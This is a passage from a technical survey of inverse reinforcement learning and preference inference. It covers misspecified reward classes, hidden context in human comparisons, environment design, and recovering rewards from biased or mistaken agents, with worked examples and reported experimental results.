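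- **Missing features.** In a version of feeding where the network saw everything relevant, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Without the inputs that tracked the food, it succeeded 4% of the time, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same inputs missing still succeeded 99% of the time.

For scratching, neither more data, a larger network, nor perfect labels was enough. Performance improved sharply only when the experimenters added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The network could already have worked this out from its other inputs, so a method can fail to find the right reward even when the class it searches contains it.

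Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibit causal confusion, so these success rates do not measure how often it happens. In a simulated running task where the true reward depends mainly on forward speed, 52,326 comparisons were enough for the inferred reward to score the better policy higher.

### Detecting an objective outside the class

Bobu and colleagues use a low value of the rationality parameter, β, as a sign that the class of preferences may be too narrow. Their method fixes the overall size of the feature weights, so that a change in scale cannot affect β, and then infers β together with the weights. A weighting that explains the person's behaviour well gets a high β, so if every weighting gets a low β, the person probably cares about something outside the class.

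Bobu and colleagues asked the 12 volunteers to guide the robot arm by hand and keep the cup away from the laptop, which was on the feature list. β was high for the right weights in ten of the 12 demonstrations. When the volunteers were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which were not on the list, β was low for every weighting. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the method inferred with high confidence that those volunteers cared about the laptop. The method would also miss the problem in the walker example, where it would infer a β of 1.68 instead of the correct value of 2.

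In a second study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved, and the robot changed its weights less when a correction was hard to explain. When the relevant feature was missing, this brought the robot's movements significantly closer to the intended ones than a method with a fixed β did. When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes. But they did not rate the robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted, which makes sense because the method can ignore a correction it cannot explain, but it cannot add a new feature.

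A low β is also ambiguous, since a wrong behavioural model can cause it too. Such a model can also create a false preference without lowering β. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys flashily packaged peanuts only because they never noticed the cheaper ones. Richer classes make detection harder, because almost any single demonstration will fit some wrong reward. Bobu and colleagues therefore expect detection in such classes to need many varied examples.

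### When people want different things

A single reward also fails when the data come from people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the method's inputs, including who is answering. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard Bradley–Terry method ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability of winning a comparison:

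$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of options. This can differ from the ranking by average benefit. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and gain 1 unit from seeing something else, while the other 20% gain 10 units from hearing about the grant. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 2, compared with 0.8 for leaving it out. But 80% of answers favour leaving it out, so the method infers a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, against the grant.

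The Borda count also depends on which options the experimenter includes. If 60% of people rank a above b above c, and 40% rank b above c above a, a beats b in a direct comparison. But b wins an average of 70% of its comparisons with the other two options, while a wins only 60%, so the inferred reward puts b first. If the experimenter removed c, which nobody ranks first, the inferred reward would put a first.

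Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the inferred ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if disagreement is distributed the same way for every option, with exceptions for some unusual distributions. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings on a common scale avoid the problem, because ordinary least-squares regression on them converges to the average.

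*Distributional* models give each option a range of values instead of a single one. A common version uses a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues made people disagree only about options numbered above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model correctly gave those options a wide range of values. It can also detect mixed instructions to raters of chatbot replies. The replies accounted for 53% of the variation in value when some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, compared with 89% and 77% for each group alone.

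Showing that people disagree does not establish which option is best on average. In this formula, the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so if 80% of answers are against mentioning the grant, the formula must still assign mentioning it a lower mean than the alternative.

The means and standard deviations are also not fully identifiable. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged. They solve this by also asking whether each reply exceeds two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), then

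$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

If 84% of people put a reply above a threshold of 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean and standard deviation are both about 1.

Fang and colleagues report that their model outperformed the alternatives on four datasets in which people or AI judges disagreed. They also cite a 2025 study by Frick in which a similar model without thresholds did about as well as Bradley–Terry, so allowing for variance may not help much by itself. But Fang and colleagues took their threshold labels from scores given by other reward models or AI judges. The theorem requires the labels to reflect the same spread of opinion as the comparisons, and a single machine score per reply does not measure that spread.

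*Mixture* models instead infer a separate reward for each of several groups. *MiCRo* (2025) combines K Bradley–Terry models, with weights that depend on the question x:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_k(A)-R_k(B))}}$$

In the grant example, a mixture can represent the two income groups separately, so a designer could weigh their interests or show them different information. But 80% agreement on one pair could also come from a single group whose members share a reward difference of 1.39 and answer noisily. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two explanations. A person's two answers would match 68% of the time if everyone answers noisily and independently, and every time if the groups have firm opinions. With only one anonymous answer per person, the method has to rely on assumptions about how the groups' rewards vary across options.

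## Choosing the environments in which the agent is observed

An agent's behaviour reveals only the preferences that its environment gives it a reason to act on. The same method can therefore recover an agent's reward well in one environment and badly in another, even when the preference class contains the true reward.

### Luck in the outcomes

Randomness makes preferences harder to recover when it weakens the link between what the agent does and what happens next. For example, the café walker on the third square, with β = 1 and a cost of 1 per moment, might face a street so icy that a step succeeds only one time in ten. Stepping is then better than waiting by only 0.47, compared with 0.9 on a dry street, so the walker steps 62% of the time instead of 71%. An observer who knows β and the chance that a step succeeds needs to see about 7,200 choices to estimate the cost to within 10%, about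 three times as many as on the dry street.

But randomness can also reveal how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. An optimal agent's choices between guaranteed outcomes show only how it ranks them. Suppose it values a at 1, c at 0, and b somewhere in between. If it chooses between b and a gamble that gives a with probability p and c otherwise, it takes b whenever b is worth more than p. By varying p, the observer can determine the value of b as precisely as they like.

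### Decisions under uncertainty

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study agents who must decide without knowing all the facts. They use inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches someone make a series of separate yes-or-no decisions and infers how that person weighs the two possible mistakes against each other. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack.

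Let q be the probability that a patient is having a heart attack, given their records and test results. An unnecessary treatment costs c and a missed heart attack costs 1 − c. (Any set of costs for the four possible outcomes reduces to this one number, provided that correct decisions cost less than mistakes.) Treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c), so the doctor should treat when

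$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q \ge c$$

A doctor with c = 0.1 considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and treats anyone whose risk is at least 10%. A doctor with c = 0.3 treats from 30%. If a perfect test settled every case, both doctors would treat the same patients, and an observer couldn't tell them apart however many records there were. An observer can distinguish them only by their decisions about patients with a risk between 10% and 30%.

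To estimate c, the observer works out q for each patient and picks a threshold that separates the treated patients from the untreated. The estimate can be wrong by more than ε only if no patient had a risk just above c, or none had a risk just below it. Suppose that a share of at least p_c ε of patients falls within ε of c on each side. The chance that m patients all miss one side is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is at most e^(−p_c ε m). Allowing for both sides, the error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

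$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.01 with 95% probability. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 3,700. Halving the error takes only twice as many decisions, because the observer is looking for the point where decisions switch and does not have to estimate a frequency. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

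The result also covers some doctors who decide badly. If the observer knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the same formula applies, with q calculated from those two measurements alone. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, the number of decisions grows as 1/ε², and the proof also requires a condition on how the doctor's possible decision rules relate to one another.

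Boltzmann-rational agents would reveal something about their preferences even in clear cases, through their mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell consider that model unrealistic here, since nobody expects a doctor to leave obvious heart attacks untreated at random. But no threshold in their own model fits an inconsistent doctor, such as one who treats a patient at 12% risk and sends another home at 14%. Their model also requires the observer to calculate the same risks as the doctor. If a doctor with c = 0.1 believes every patient's risk is twice what it really is, they treat patients whose true risk is at least 5%, and the observer infers c = 0.05. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it does not show how much these problems matter with real doctors.

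### What the agent has no chance to show

A recording of an agent's behavior can be too short to reveal its goal. *Data for IRL*, a forum post, gives an example in which part of a route would be optimal for reaching any of six states, so the observer can't tell which one holds the reward. The necessary length depends on how far ahead the agent looks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses demonstrations of ln(12/ε)/(1 − γ) moves, after which discounting makes any further reward negligible. With a tolerance ε of 0.1, that is 48 moves for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 479 for a γ of 0.99.

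Even a long recording misses rewards in places where the agent never goes. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a maze with three equally good goal squares. The agent walks to the nearest one, so an observer who watches it only in this maze cannot find the other two.

An environment can also offer many options that don't differ in the right ways. Amin and colleagues measure this with a score called *spread*. Write the features of the K options as the columns of a table X, and subtract the average column from each. The spread is the smallest singular value of the result (for d features, the d-th largest), which measures how much the options vary in the direction in which they vary least. If the observer can add known bonuses to the features but cannot change the options, some sequence of bonuses brings the error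 in every weight down to at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}(X)}$$

where ε is the largest loss that the person tolerates without correcting the observer's choice. Suppose three routes have speed and noise scores of (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The spread is 0.29 and the limit is 3.5ε. If the scores are (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0) and (0.25, 0.3), speed and noise nearly always go together. The spread falls to 0.029 and the limit rises to 35ε. If the two scores were equal on every route, the spread would be zero, and the observer could never separate the two weights.

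Observing an agent in several environments can reveal preferences that a single environment leaves unclear, as Cao and colleagues prove for ideal conditions. But the additional environments must involve different preferences. *Data for IRL* contrasts debates about nuclear disarmament, which reveal how people value safety, with debates about Covid-19 measures, where freedom matters as well. More recordings of the disarmament debates would not show how people trade safety off against freedom.

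### Letting the observer pick the task

Choosing the tasks can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Amin and colleagues consider a person whose reward has a fixed part θ, which the observer wants to learn, and a known bonus that changes from task to task. The observer uses a simple environment in which the person can either stay in their current state or leave for a reference state worth zero. The observer then runs a binary search:

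1. Start with the range of possible values for θ in each state, from −1 to 1.
2. Set the bonus in each state to minus the midpoint of its range.
3. If the person stays, keep the upper half of the range. If they leave, keep the lower half.
4. Repeat with the new range.

Suppose sitting in the park is worth 0.3 to the walker. With no bonus or charge, the walker stays, so the value is between 0 and 1. With a charge of 0.5 they leave, and with a charge of 0.25 they stay, so it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Seven tasks determine the value to within 0.01. Since each demonstration shows what the walker would do in every state, seven tasks are enough for any number of states.

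The search is this fast because it assumes the person never makes a mistake. A Boltzmann-rational walker chooses almost at random when the bonus nearly cancels the value of the park, and one wrong choice makes the search discard the half of the range that contains the true value. The search also assumes the person values the bonus at exactly its stated size.

Often an observer cannot choose the tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues design an assistant that acts on the person's behalf in whatever tasks come up, and count a mistake whenever it loses more than ε. The assistant keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains all the weights it still considers possible, and acts on the weights at the centre. After a mistake, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the assistant draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.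 With d weights, the number of mistakes is at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of whole policies, the limit grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

A smaller limit on mistakes is possible when the assistant has a finite list of candidate rewards and sees a correct demonstration after every task. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) cites a proof by Joshi and colleagues (2025) that some algorithm then makes at most log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of candidates. Ten weights with ten possible values each give 10 billion candidates, so the limit would be 33 mistakes.

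An assistant can make few mistakes without recovering the reward. If the same task comes up every day, it can keep copying the first demonstration without learning anything about the person's other preferences.

### Choosing the next environment

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a selection rule that allows for noisy experts. It looks for the environment where acting on current knowledge of the reward would be most costly:

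$$\max_T\;\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

Here T is an environment, π is a policy, and the average is over rewards drawn from the posterior. V\* is the value of the best policy for each reward, and V^π is the value of the policy that the observer would use without knowing which reward is true. In each round, the method does the following:

1. It draws a sample of plausible rewards, given all the demonstrations so far.
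2. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss over those rewards.
3. It selects the environment where this smallest loss is largest.
4. It records the expert there and updates the posterior.

Suppose a walker always goes to the nearest café, which is worth 1 to them. A second café is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and a tea stall is worth 0.4. With everything open, going to the nearest café is best in either case, so the expected loss is 0. If only the nearest café is closed, the best plan is to try the second one. Half the time this loses 0.4 compared with the tea stall, so the expected loss is 0.2. If everything is closed, no choice matters and the expected loss is 0 again. The rule therefore selects the street where only the nearest café is closed, and the walker's next trip shows whether the second café is worth more to them than the tea stall.

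If the largest expected loss falls to zero, the average of the remaining plausible rewards gives an optimal policy in every environment on the observer's list. It may still fail in environments not on the list.

In the maze with three goals, the observer could add or move obstacles and saw the expert walk through each maze twice. Three mazes chosen by the rule were enough to locate all three goals and the strips of lava. Three random mazes did not reveal all the goals, partly because the obstacles sometimes left the expert with no route to any of them. Eight random mazes still weren't enough in a follow-up that excluded blocked ones. These are illustrations on individual mazes, so they do not give a success rate.

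### Reusing the reward under changed dynamics

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether inferred rewards worked in environments where the expert had never acted. They used three simulated robots (Hopper, which hops on one leg, HalfCheetah, which runs, and Swimmer, which wriggles through a fluid) and a maze with continuous movement. They changed the walls, the gravity or the robots' bodies to make 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing.

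Each method learned from 50 expert trajectories. For standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, all of them came from the original environment. For two extended versions, they came from five environments (ten for the maze), chosen at random for one version and with an approximation of the selection rule for the other. Both extended versions fitted a single reward for all the environments, plus a separate shaping term for each, so that the shared reward did not have to account for differences between environments.

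The experimenters then trained a new policy on the inferred reward in each test environment and scored it on the true reward. The table gives returns with standard errors, normalised so that 1 is the expert's performance. The first column is for a policy that copies the expert's actions in the original environment.

| Task | Copying | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
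| Maze | 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.53 ± 0.12 | 0.71 ± 0.02 |
| Hopper | −0.06 | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.04 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.14 | 0.16 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.11 | 0.35 ± 0.13 |
| Swimmer | 1.30 | 0.44 ± 0.08 | 0.53 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.12 |

Using several environments clearly helped in Hopper and probably helped in HalfCheetah. The evidence that choosing them carefully beats choosing at random is weaker. The gains of 0.18 in the maze and 0.16 in Swimmer are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors, and the other two tasks show no gain. Random choice was also at a disadvantage in the maze because one of the 20 demonstration environments disabled the agent completely, and the selection rule avoided that environment in all five runs.

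The rule did better in small random problems with 50 states, where the method could use the posterior directly. Across five such problems, each with 500 test environments, the environments chosen by the rule led to smaller average losses than random ones in every round.

More data from one environment did little to make up for the lack of variety. In the continuous maze, the standard method did not improve significantly as the number of trajectories grew. With chosen environments, the return in the demonstration mazes rose to about 0.65 after 25 trajectories and then levelled off. Choosing environments takes more computing time, however, because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

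Swimmer is a poor test of whether a reward transfers, because copying the expert worked better there than training on any inferred reward. Low scores on the other tasks may be partly due to too little training, because the experimenters trained each new policy for a fixed number of steps.

### Test suites

Small gridworlds and random decision problems avoid this problem, because a computer can find the optimal policy for any reward exactly. They are also easy to inspect. In a maze, for example, an experimenter can see which squares the method has wrongly marked as goals. But success on a few dozen squares is little evidence that a method will work on problems with continuous movement or many features.

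*DERAIL* (2020) is a suite of diagnostic tasks, each designed to test one capability in isolation so that a failure points to a particular weakness. Its results confirmed that performance depends heavily on implementation details, so a difference between two methods may come from their code rather than the ideas behind them.

Continuous-control tasks are closer to robotics, but researchers often use different versions under the same name. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is known to fail on the standard version of Ant, a four-legged robot. Kleine Buening and colleagues used that version and note that two earlier studies used modified ones. Most suites use expert demonstrators with correct beliefs. *Data for IRL* calls for a shared benchmark that includes mistaken beliefs and missing information, partly to discourage researchers from picking easy tests that suit their methods.

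### Task success and the true reward

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both task success and agreement with the true reward. Most methods for large problems alternate between adjusting a reward and retraining a policy. This one trains a model to imitate the expert, then works out the action values from how the model's action probabilities change between slightly different actions. That leaves one unknown number per state, the ambiguity Cao and colleagues describe. The method resolves it by favoring small rewards and giving finished states a value of zero, and then calculates the reward. It was two to three times as fast as the fastest alternative on most tasks.

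The tests covered three sizes of PointMaze, in which a ball moves through a maze, and three robotics tasks: Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm does four kitchen jobs; Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place; and Adroit Pen, where a robotic hand turns a pen. The table shows the correlation between the inferred rewards and the environment's own reward on the same states and actions. The figures in brackets are the best results among eight other methods.

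| Task | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.91 (0.86) |
| PointMaze, medium | 0.76 (0.74) | 0.82 (0.84) |
| PointMaze, large | 0.84 (0.77) | 0.87 (0.81) |
| Franka Kitchen | 0.67 (0.63) | 0.81 (0.77) |
| Push-T | 0.72 (0.83) | 0.81 (0.79) |
| Adroit Pen | 0.79 (0.78) | 0.85 (0.72) |

No single alternative did as well on average, but many of the leads are small, and Chen and colleagues give no error margins for these correlations.

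Policies trained on the inferred rewards solved the small maze 98% of the time, the medium maze 39% and the large maze 31%, although the correlation was as high in the large maze as in the small one. Longer mazes are harder for the algorithm that trains the policy, so a low success rate may not mean that the inferred reward is wrong. To find out, an experimenter would have to train policies on the true reward with the same algorithm and compare the success rates.

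A high success rate is also weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct, because the policies were tested in the environment that produced the demonstrations. Many wrong rewards lead to the goal there, including one that only rewards copying the expert's moves. For Push-T and Adroit Pen, the main test was whether the inferred reward scored good trajectories above bad ones, which it can do even if it misranks most of the trajectories in between.

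Comparing the inferred reward with a known one is more direct, but the correlations penalise potential shaping, which is harmless, and can miss large errors in rare states. The demonstrators may also have been pursuing something other than the environment's reward, since Chen and colleagues could not verify which policies had produced the robotics demonstrations.

The results also depend on settings such as the margin by which the method assumes the expert's action beats nearby actions. In the small maze, the success rate was 98% with a margin of 1, 57% with a margin of 0.5, and 61% with a margin of 2. These settings would be hard to choose for a person, whose true reward is unknown, because there would be no success rates to compare.

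## Simulated agents with known biases

How well a method recovers a reward also depends on the agent's biases. People have unknown mixtures of biases, but experimenters can simulate agents that have the same reward function and differ only in their bias.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared eight kinds of biased agent with a rational one. A rational agent can work out the value of every state by repeating the Bellman update until the values settle:

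$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

Each biased agent uses the same update with one part changed.

| Bias | Change to the update | Effect of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The maximum becomes an average weighted by e^(βQ) | Small β gives nearly random choice |
| Illusion of control | Each probability P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 | Above 1, likely outcomes seem more certain than they are; below 1, all outcomes seem more equally likely |
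| Optimism | Each P is multiplied by e^(ω × the value of the outcome), then rescaled | Positive ω gives optimism, negative ω pessimism |
| Loss aversion (prospect bias) | A gain of r counts as ln(1 + r), a loss of r as −c ln(1 + r) | Large c makes losses dominate |
| Peak focus (extremal bias) | r + γV becomes the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | At α = 1, only the best moment of the path counts |
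| Myopic discounting | A smaller γ | Near 0, only the immediate reward counts |
| Myopic planning | Only h rounds of the update | The agent looks h moves ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r + γV becomes (r + V)/(1 + kV) | Large k favours immediate rewards |

Suppose a step on an icy street succeeds half the time, and success is worth 1 more than failure. An optimistic walker with ω = 1 expects to succeed 73% of the time, and one with ω = 3.16 expects to succeed 96% of the time.

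### Recovery in random environments

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to either of two states. Three of the states each carried one of four possible rewards, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and knew both the type and the strength of the agent's bias. With so few candidates, a computer can calculate the exact posterior, so none of the error came from approximation. The score was log loss, so an observer who considered all 64 candidates equally likely would score ln 64, or 4.16.

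With enough data, the observer recovered the reward better from a biased agent than from the rational agent for at least one setting of every type of bias except loss aversion. The advantage grew with the length of the recording. At 30 steps, the observer recovered the reward best from an optimistic agent (ω = 3.16), followed by the illusion-of-control agent (n = 0.1) and the noisy agent (β = 10).

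The second agent's name is misleading because the agent underestimates its control. With n = 0.1, it estimates that a step succeeds only 55% of the time when the true rate is 90%.

Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each bias after seeing the results, then tested those settings against the rational agent on the same data. The differences were highly significant and, with so many simulated trajectories, are unlikely to be due to chance. But the test shows only that some amount of each bias can improve recovery. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made it worse, and there is no reason to expect a real person to have the most helpful amount of optimism.

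The results were similar in an icy 5 × 5 gridworld with holes, where the agent moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and there were 25 candidate rewards.

### Why a biased agent can reveal more

Chan and colleagues explain the result with *mutual information*. Let d(θ) be the policy that an agent follows when its reward is θ. The mutual information between the two is

$$I(\theta;\, d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$$

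where H(θ) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward beforehand, and H(θ | d(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the whole policy. The remaining uncertainty equals the average log loss under the correct behavioural model, so no method can improve on the prior by more than the mutual information. A rational agent chooses the policy that earns the most, whether or not an agent with a different reward would have chosen the same one.

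Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between an action worth θ, which may be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and an action worth nothing. A rational agent always takes the first, so its behaviour contains no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the first action 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, depending on θ. An observer with unlimited data can therefore identify θ exactly, which removes all of the initial uncertainty of ln 4, or 1.39. A single choice removes only about 0.05, which helps explain why the benefit of bias increased with longer recordings. Chan and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that the gap between the two agents can be arbitrarily large.

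Other biases can make behaviour depend on the reward in more situations. In one gridworld example, the larger reward is worth 4, and the smaller one is worth either 1 or 0. The rational agent walks around a hole to the larger reward in both cases. A myopic agent that looks five moves ahead goes for the smaller reward only when it is worth 1, so an observer can tell from its path what the smaller reward is worth.

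This extra information matters when the environment changes. Suppose the first action in the two-action example stops working, and the only way to earn θ is now a gamble that loses 1 when it fails. Whether to gamble depends on θ, which cannot be inferred from a rational agent's earlier choices.

However, part of the biased agents' advantage in the random environments comes from revealing the scale of the rewards, which does not affect what a rational agent does there. Those environments contained no rewards besides the three unknown ones, so doubling all three would never change a rational agent's behavior, but log loss treats the doubled rewards as a different answer. Noisy and optimistic agents reveal the scale because they behave differently when the rewards double. The agent that underestimates its control does not reveal the scale, so scale cannot explain why it was more informative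 than the rational agent.

### Short-sighted drivers

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver who wants to merge between two slower cars. The driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. The observer knows how far ahead the driver plans. The log loss measures how well the observer infers which of four weights the driver puts on keeping to a target speed. An observer who gives all four weights equal probability scores ln 4, or 1.386.

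| Planning horizon (steps) | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver with the longest horizon merged in much the same way whatever weight it put on speed, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about that weight. With a horizon of 3 or 5, a driver that put enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake the car in front. Telling overtaking from merging is enough to explain the two lower scores. An observer who can only distinguish these two behaviours has a log loss of 0.693 if two of the four weights lead to overtaking, and 0.824 if only one does.

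The last two columns come from a different method, which returns a single estimate of the weights. Chan and colleagues started the method's search at the true weights, so the cosine similarity of 0.999 shows only that the data did not pull the estimate away from the right answer. A search that started elsewhere might not have found it. The driver with a horizon of 5 led to a higher return than the one with a horizon of 3, despite the lower cosine similarity. All the figures come from a single traffic scene and have no error margins. Each time step is 0.1 seconds, so even the longest horizon covers only 0.7 seconds. The table therefore compares more and less short-sighted drivers and does not include a fully rational one.

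### The cost of ignoring the bias

In the results above, the observer knew the agent's bias exactly. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who assumed that every agent was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. In both the random environments and the driving task, this mistake affected the results far more than the type of bias did when the observer had the correct model. The observer's log loss could even be higher than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept to the prior.

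For example, a walker passes a bakery worth 1 on the way to a café worth 2. The walker looks only a few steps ahead, so they don't notice the café and always stop at the bakery. An observer thinks the café is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5. The observer also assumes that the walker compares the total reward of each option and chooses Boltzmann-rationally with β = 1. Under that assumption, the walker would stop at the bakery 27% of the time if the café is worth 2 and 62% if it is worth 0.5.

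| Trips observed | Probability given to the true value | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 7% | 2.60 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 8.39 |

By contrast, an observer who knows the walker is short-sighted learns nothing from these trips and stays at 0.69. The same is true of an observer who thinks the walker looks two steps ahead instead of three, as long as the café is out of sight in both cases.

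Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in the random environments. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed only noise. Confusing the two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, also did much less harm than leaving out myopia altogether. These simulations tested only particular mistakes, so a slightly wrong model could do more harm in other cases. Chan and colleagues also caution that an observer needs a precise model of the bias to do better with a biased agent than with a rational one.

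### Temptation and false beliefs

Earlier work built models of particular biases into the inference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) modelled agents who discount hyperbolically, so that a reward d moves away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and delays in days, such an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. It prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30th day comes it will prefer the $100.

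Evans and colleagues distinguish a *naive* agent, who does not foresee this change of mind, from a *sophisticated* agent, who does. Suppose a vegetarian meal is worth 20 and a doughnut 10. The doughnut shop is three moves away, and the vegetarian café is two moves beyond it. At the start, the meal counts as 3.3 and the doughnut as 2.5, so the naive agent sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut counts as 10 and the meal as only 6.7, so the agent goes in. If a six-move route to the café avoids the shop, the sophisticated agent takes it, because the meal then counts as 2.9 at the start, still more than the doughnut.

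The method takes many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and calculates how probable each is given the agent's path. In one test, an agent went to a doughnut shop in two episodes and took a detour to the vegetarian café in a third. The method gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because temptation explains both the detour and the doughnuts. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

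Ignorance can also explain the same path. If a noodle shop on the detour is closed, the agent may have set off for noodles without knowing it was closed, then settled for the café. When the method allows for false beliefs, it therefore does not rule out either explanation.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of people who saw the same paths. In one experiment, 120 people who knew that the agent was well informed and had gone to the café before rated possible explanations. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In a second experiment, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and the three most likely kinds matched those inferred by the method. Of 50 people asked about the three episodes, 54% thought that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±7 points,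 but that is one standard error for 50 people. The interval should be about ±14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split.

These comparisons show that people find the explanations plausible. They do not measure how often the method finds the true preference, because the standard was human judgement rather than a reward the experimenters had built in.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used known rewards. Their simulated user tries to reach a target on a 7 × 7 grid but is wrong about what the keys do. For example, the user may press "left" to go left but move down. An observer who assumes that the user knows what the keys do will infer that the user wants to go down.

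Reddy and colleagues first learn the user's beliefs from tasks whose rewards the observer knows, then use those beliefs to infer the reward in a new task. They look for the beliefs under which the user's key presses would have been close to optimal. One known task is not enough, because the belief that every key leads straight to the target would explain any behaviour. Any of the grid's 49 squares can be the target, which allows up to 49 tasks. They collected 1,000 demonstrations for each training task, and the learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks increased.

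The experimenters then optimised a policy for each inferred reward and scored it on the true reward, over ten tasks with ten runs each. The standard maximum-causal-entropy method failed when it assumed the user knew the keys, but recovered accurate rewards when it used the learned beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Success therefore depends on having many tasks with known rewards, and a user whose false beliefs are the same in all of them.

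Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play a spacecraft-landing game. The players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. They landed significantly more often when software used this finding to translate their key presses into the movements they seemed to intend. This suggests that the beliefs the method inferred were useful, but the experiment did not test whether it could recover the players' rewards.

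### Agents who plan only a little at a time

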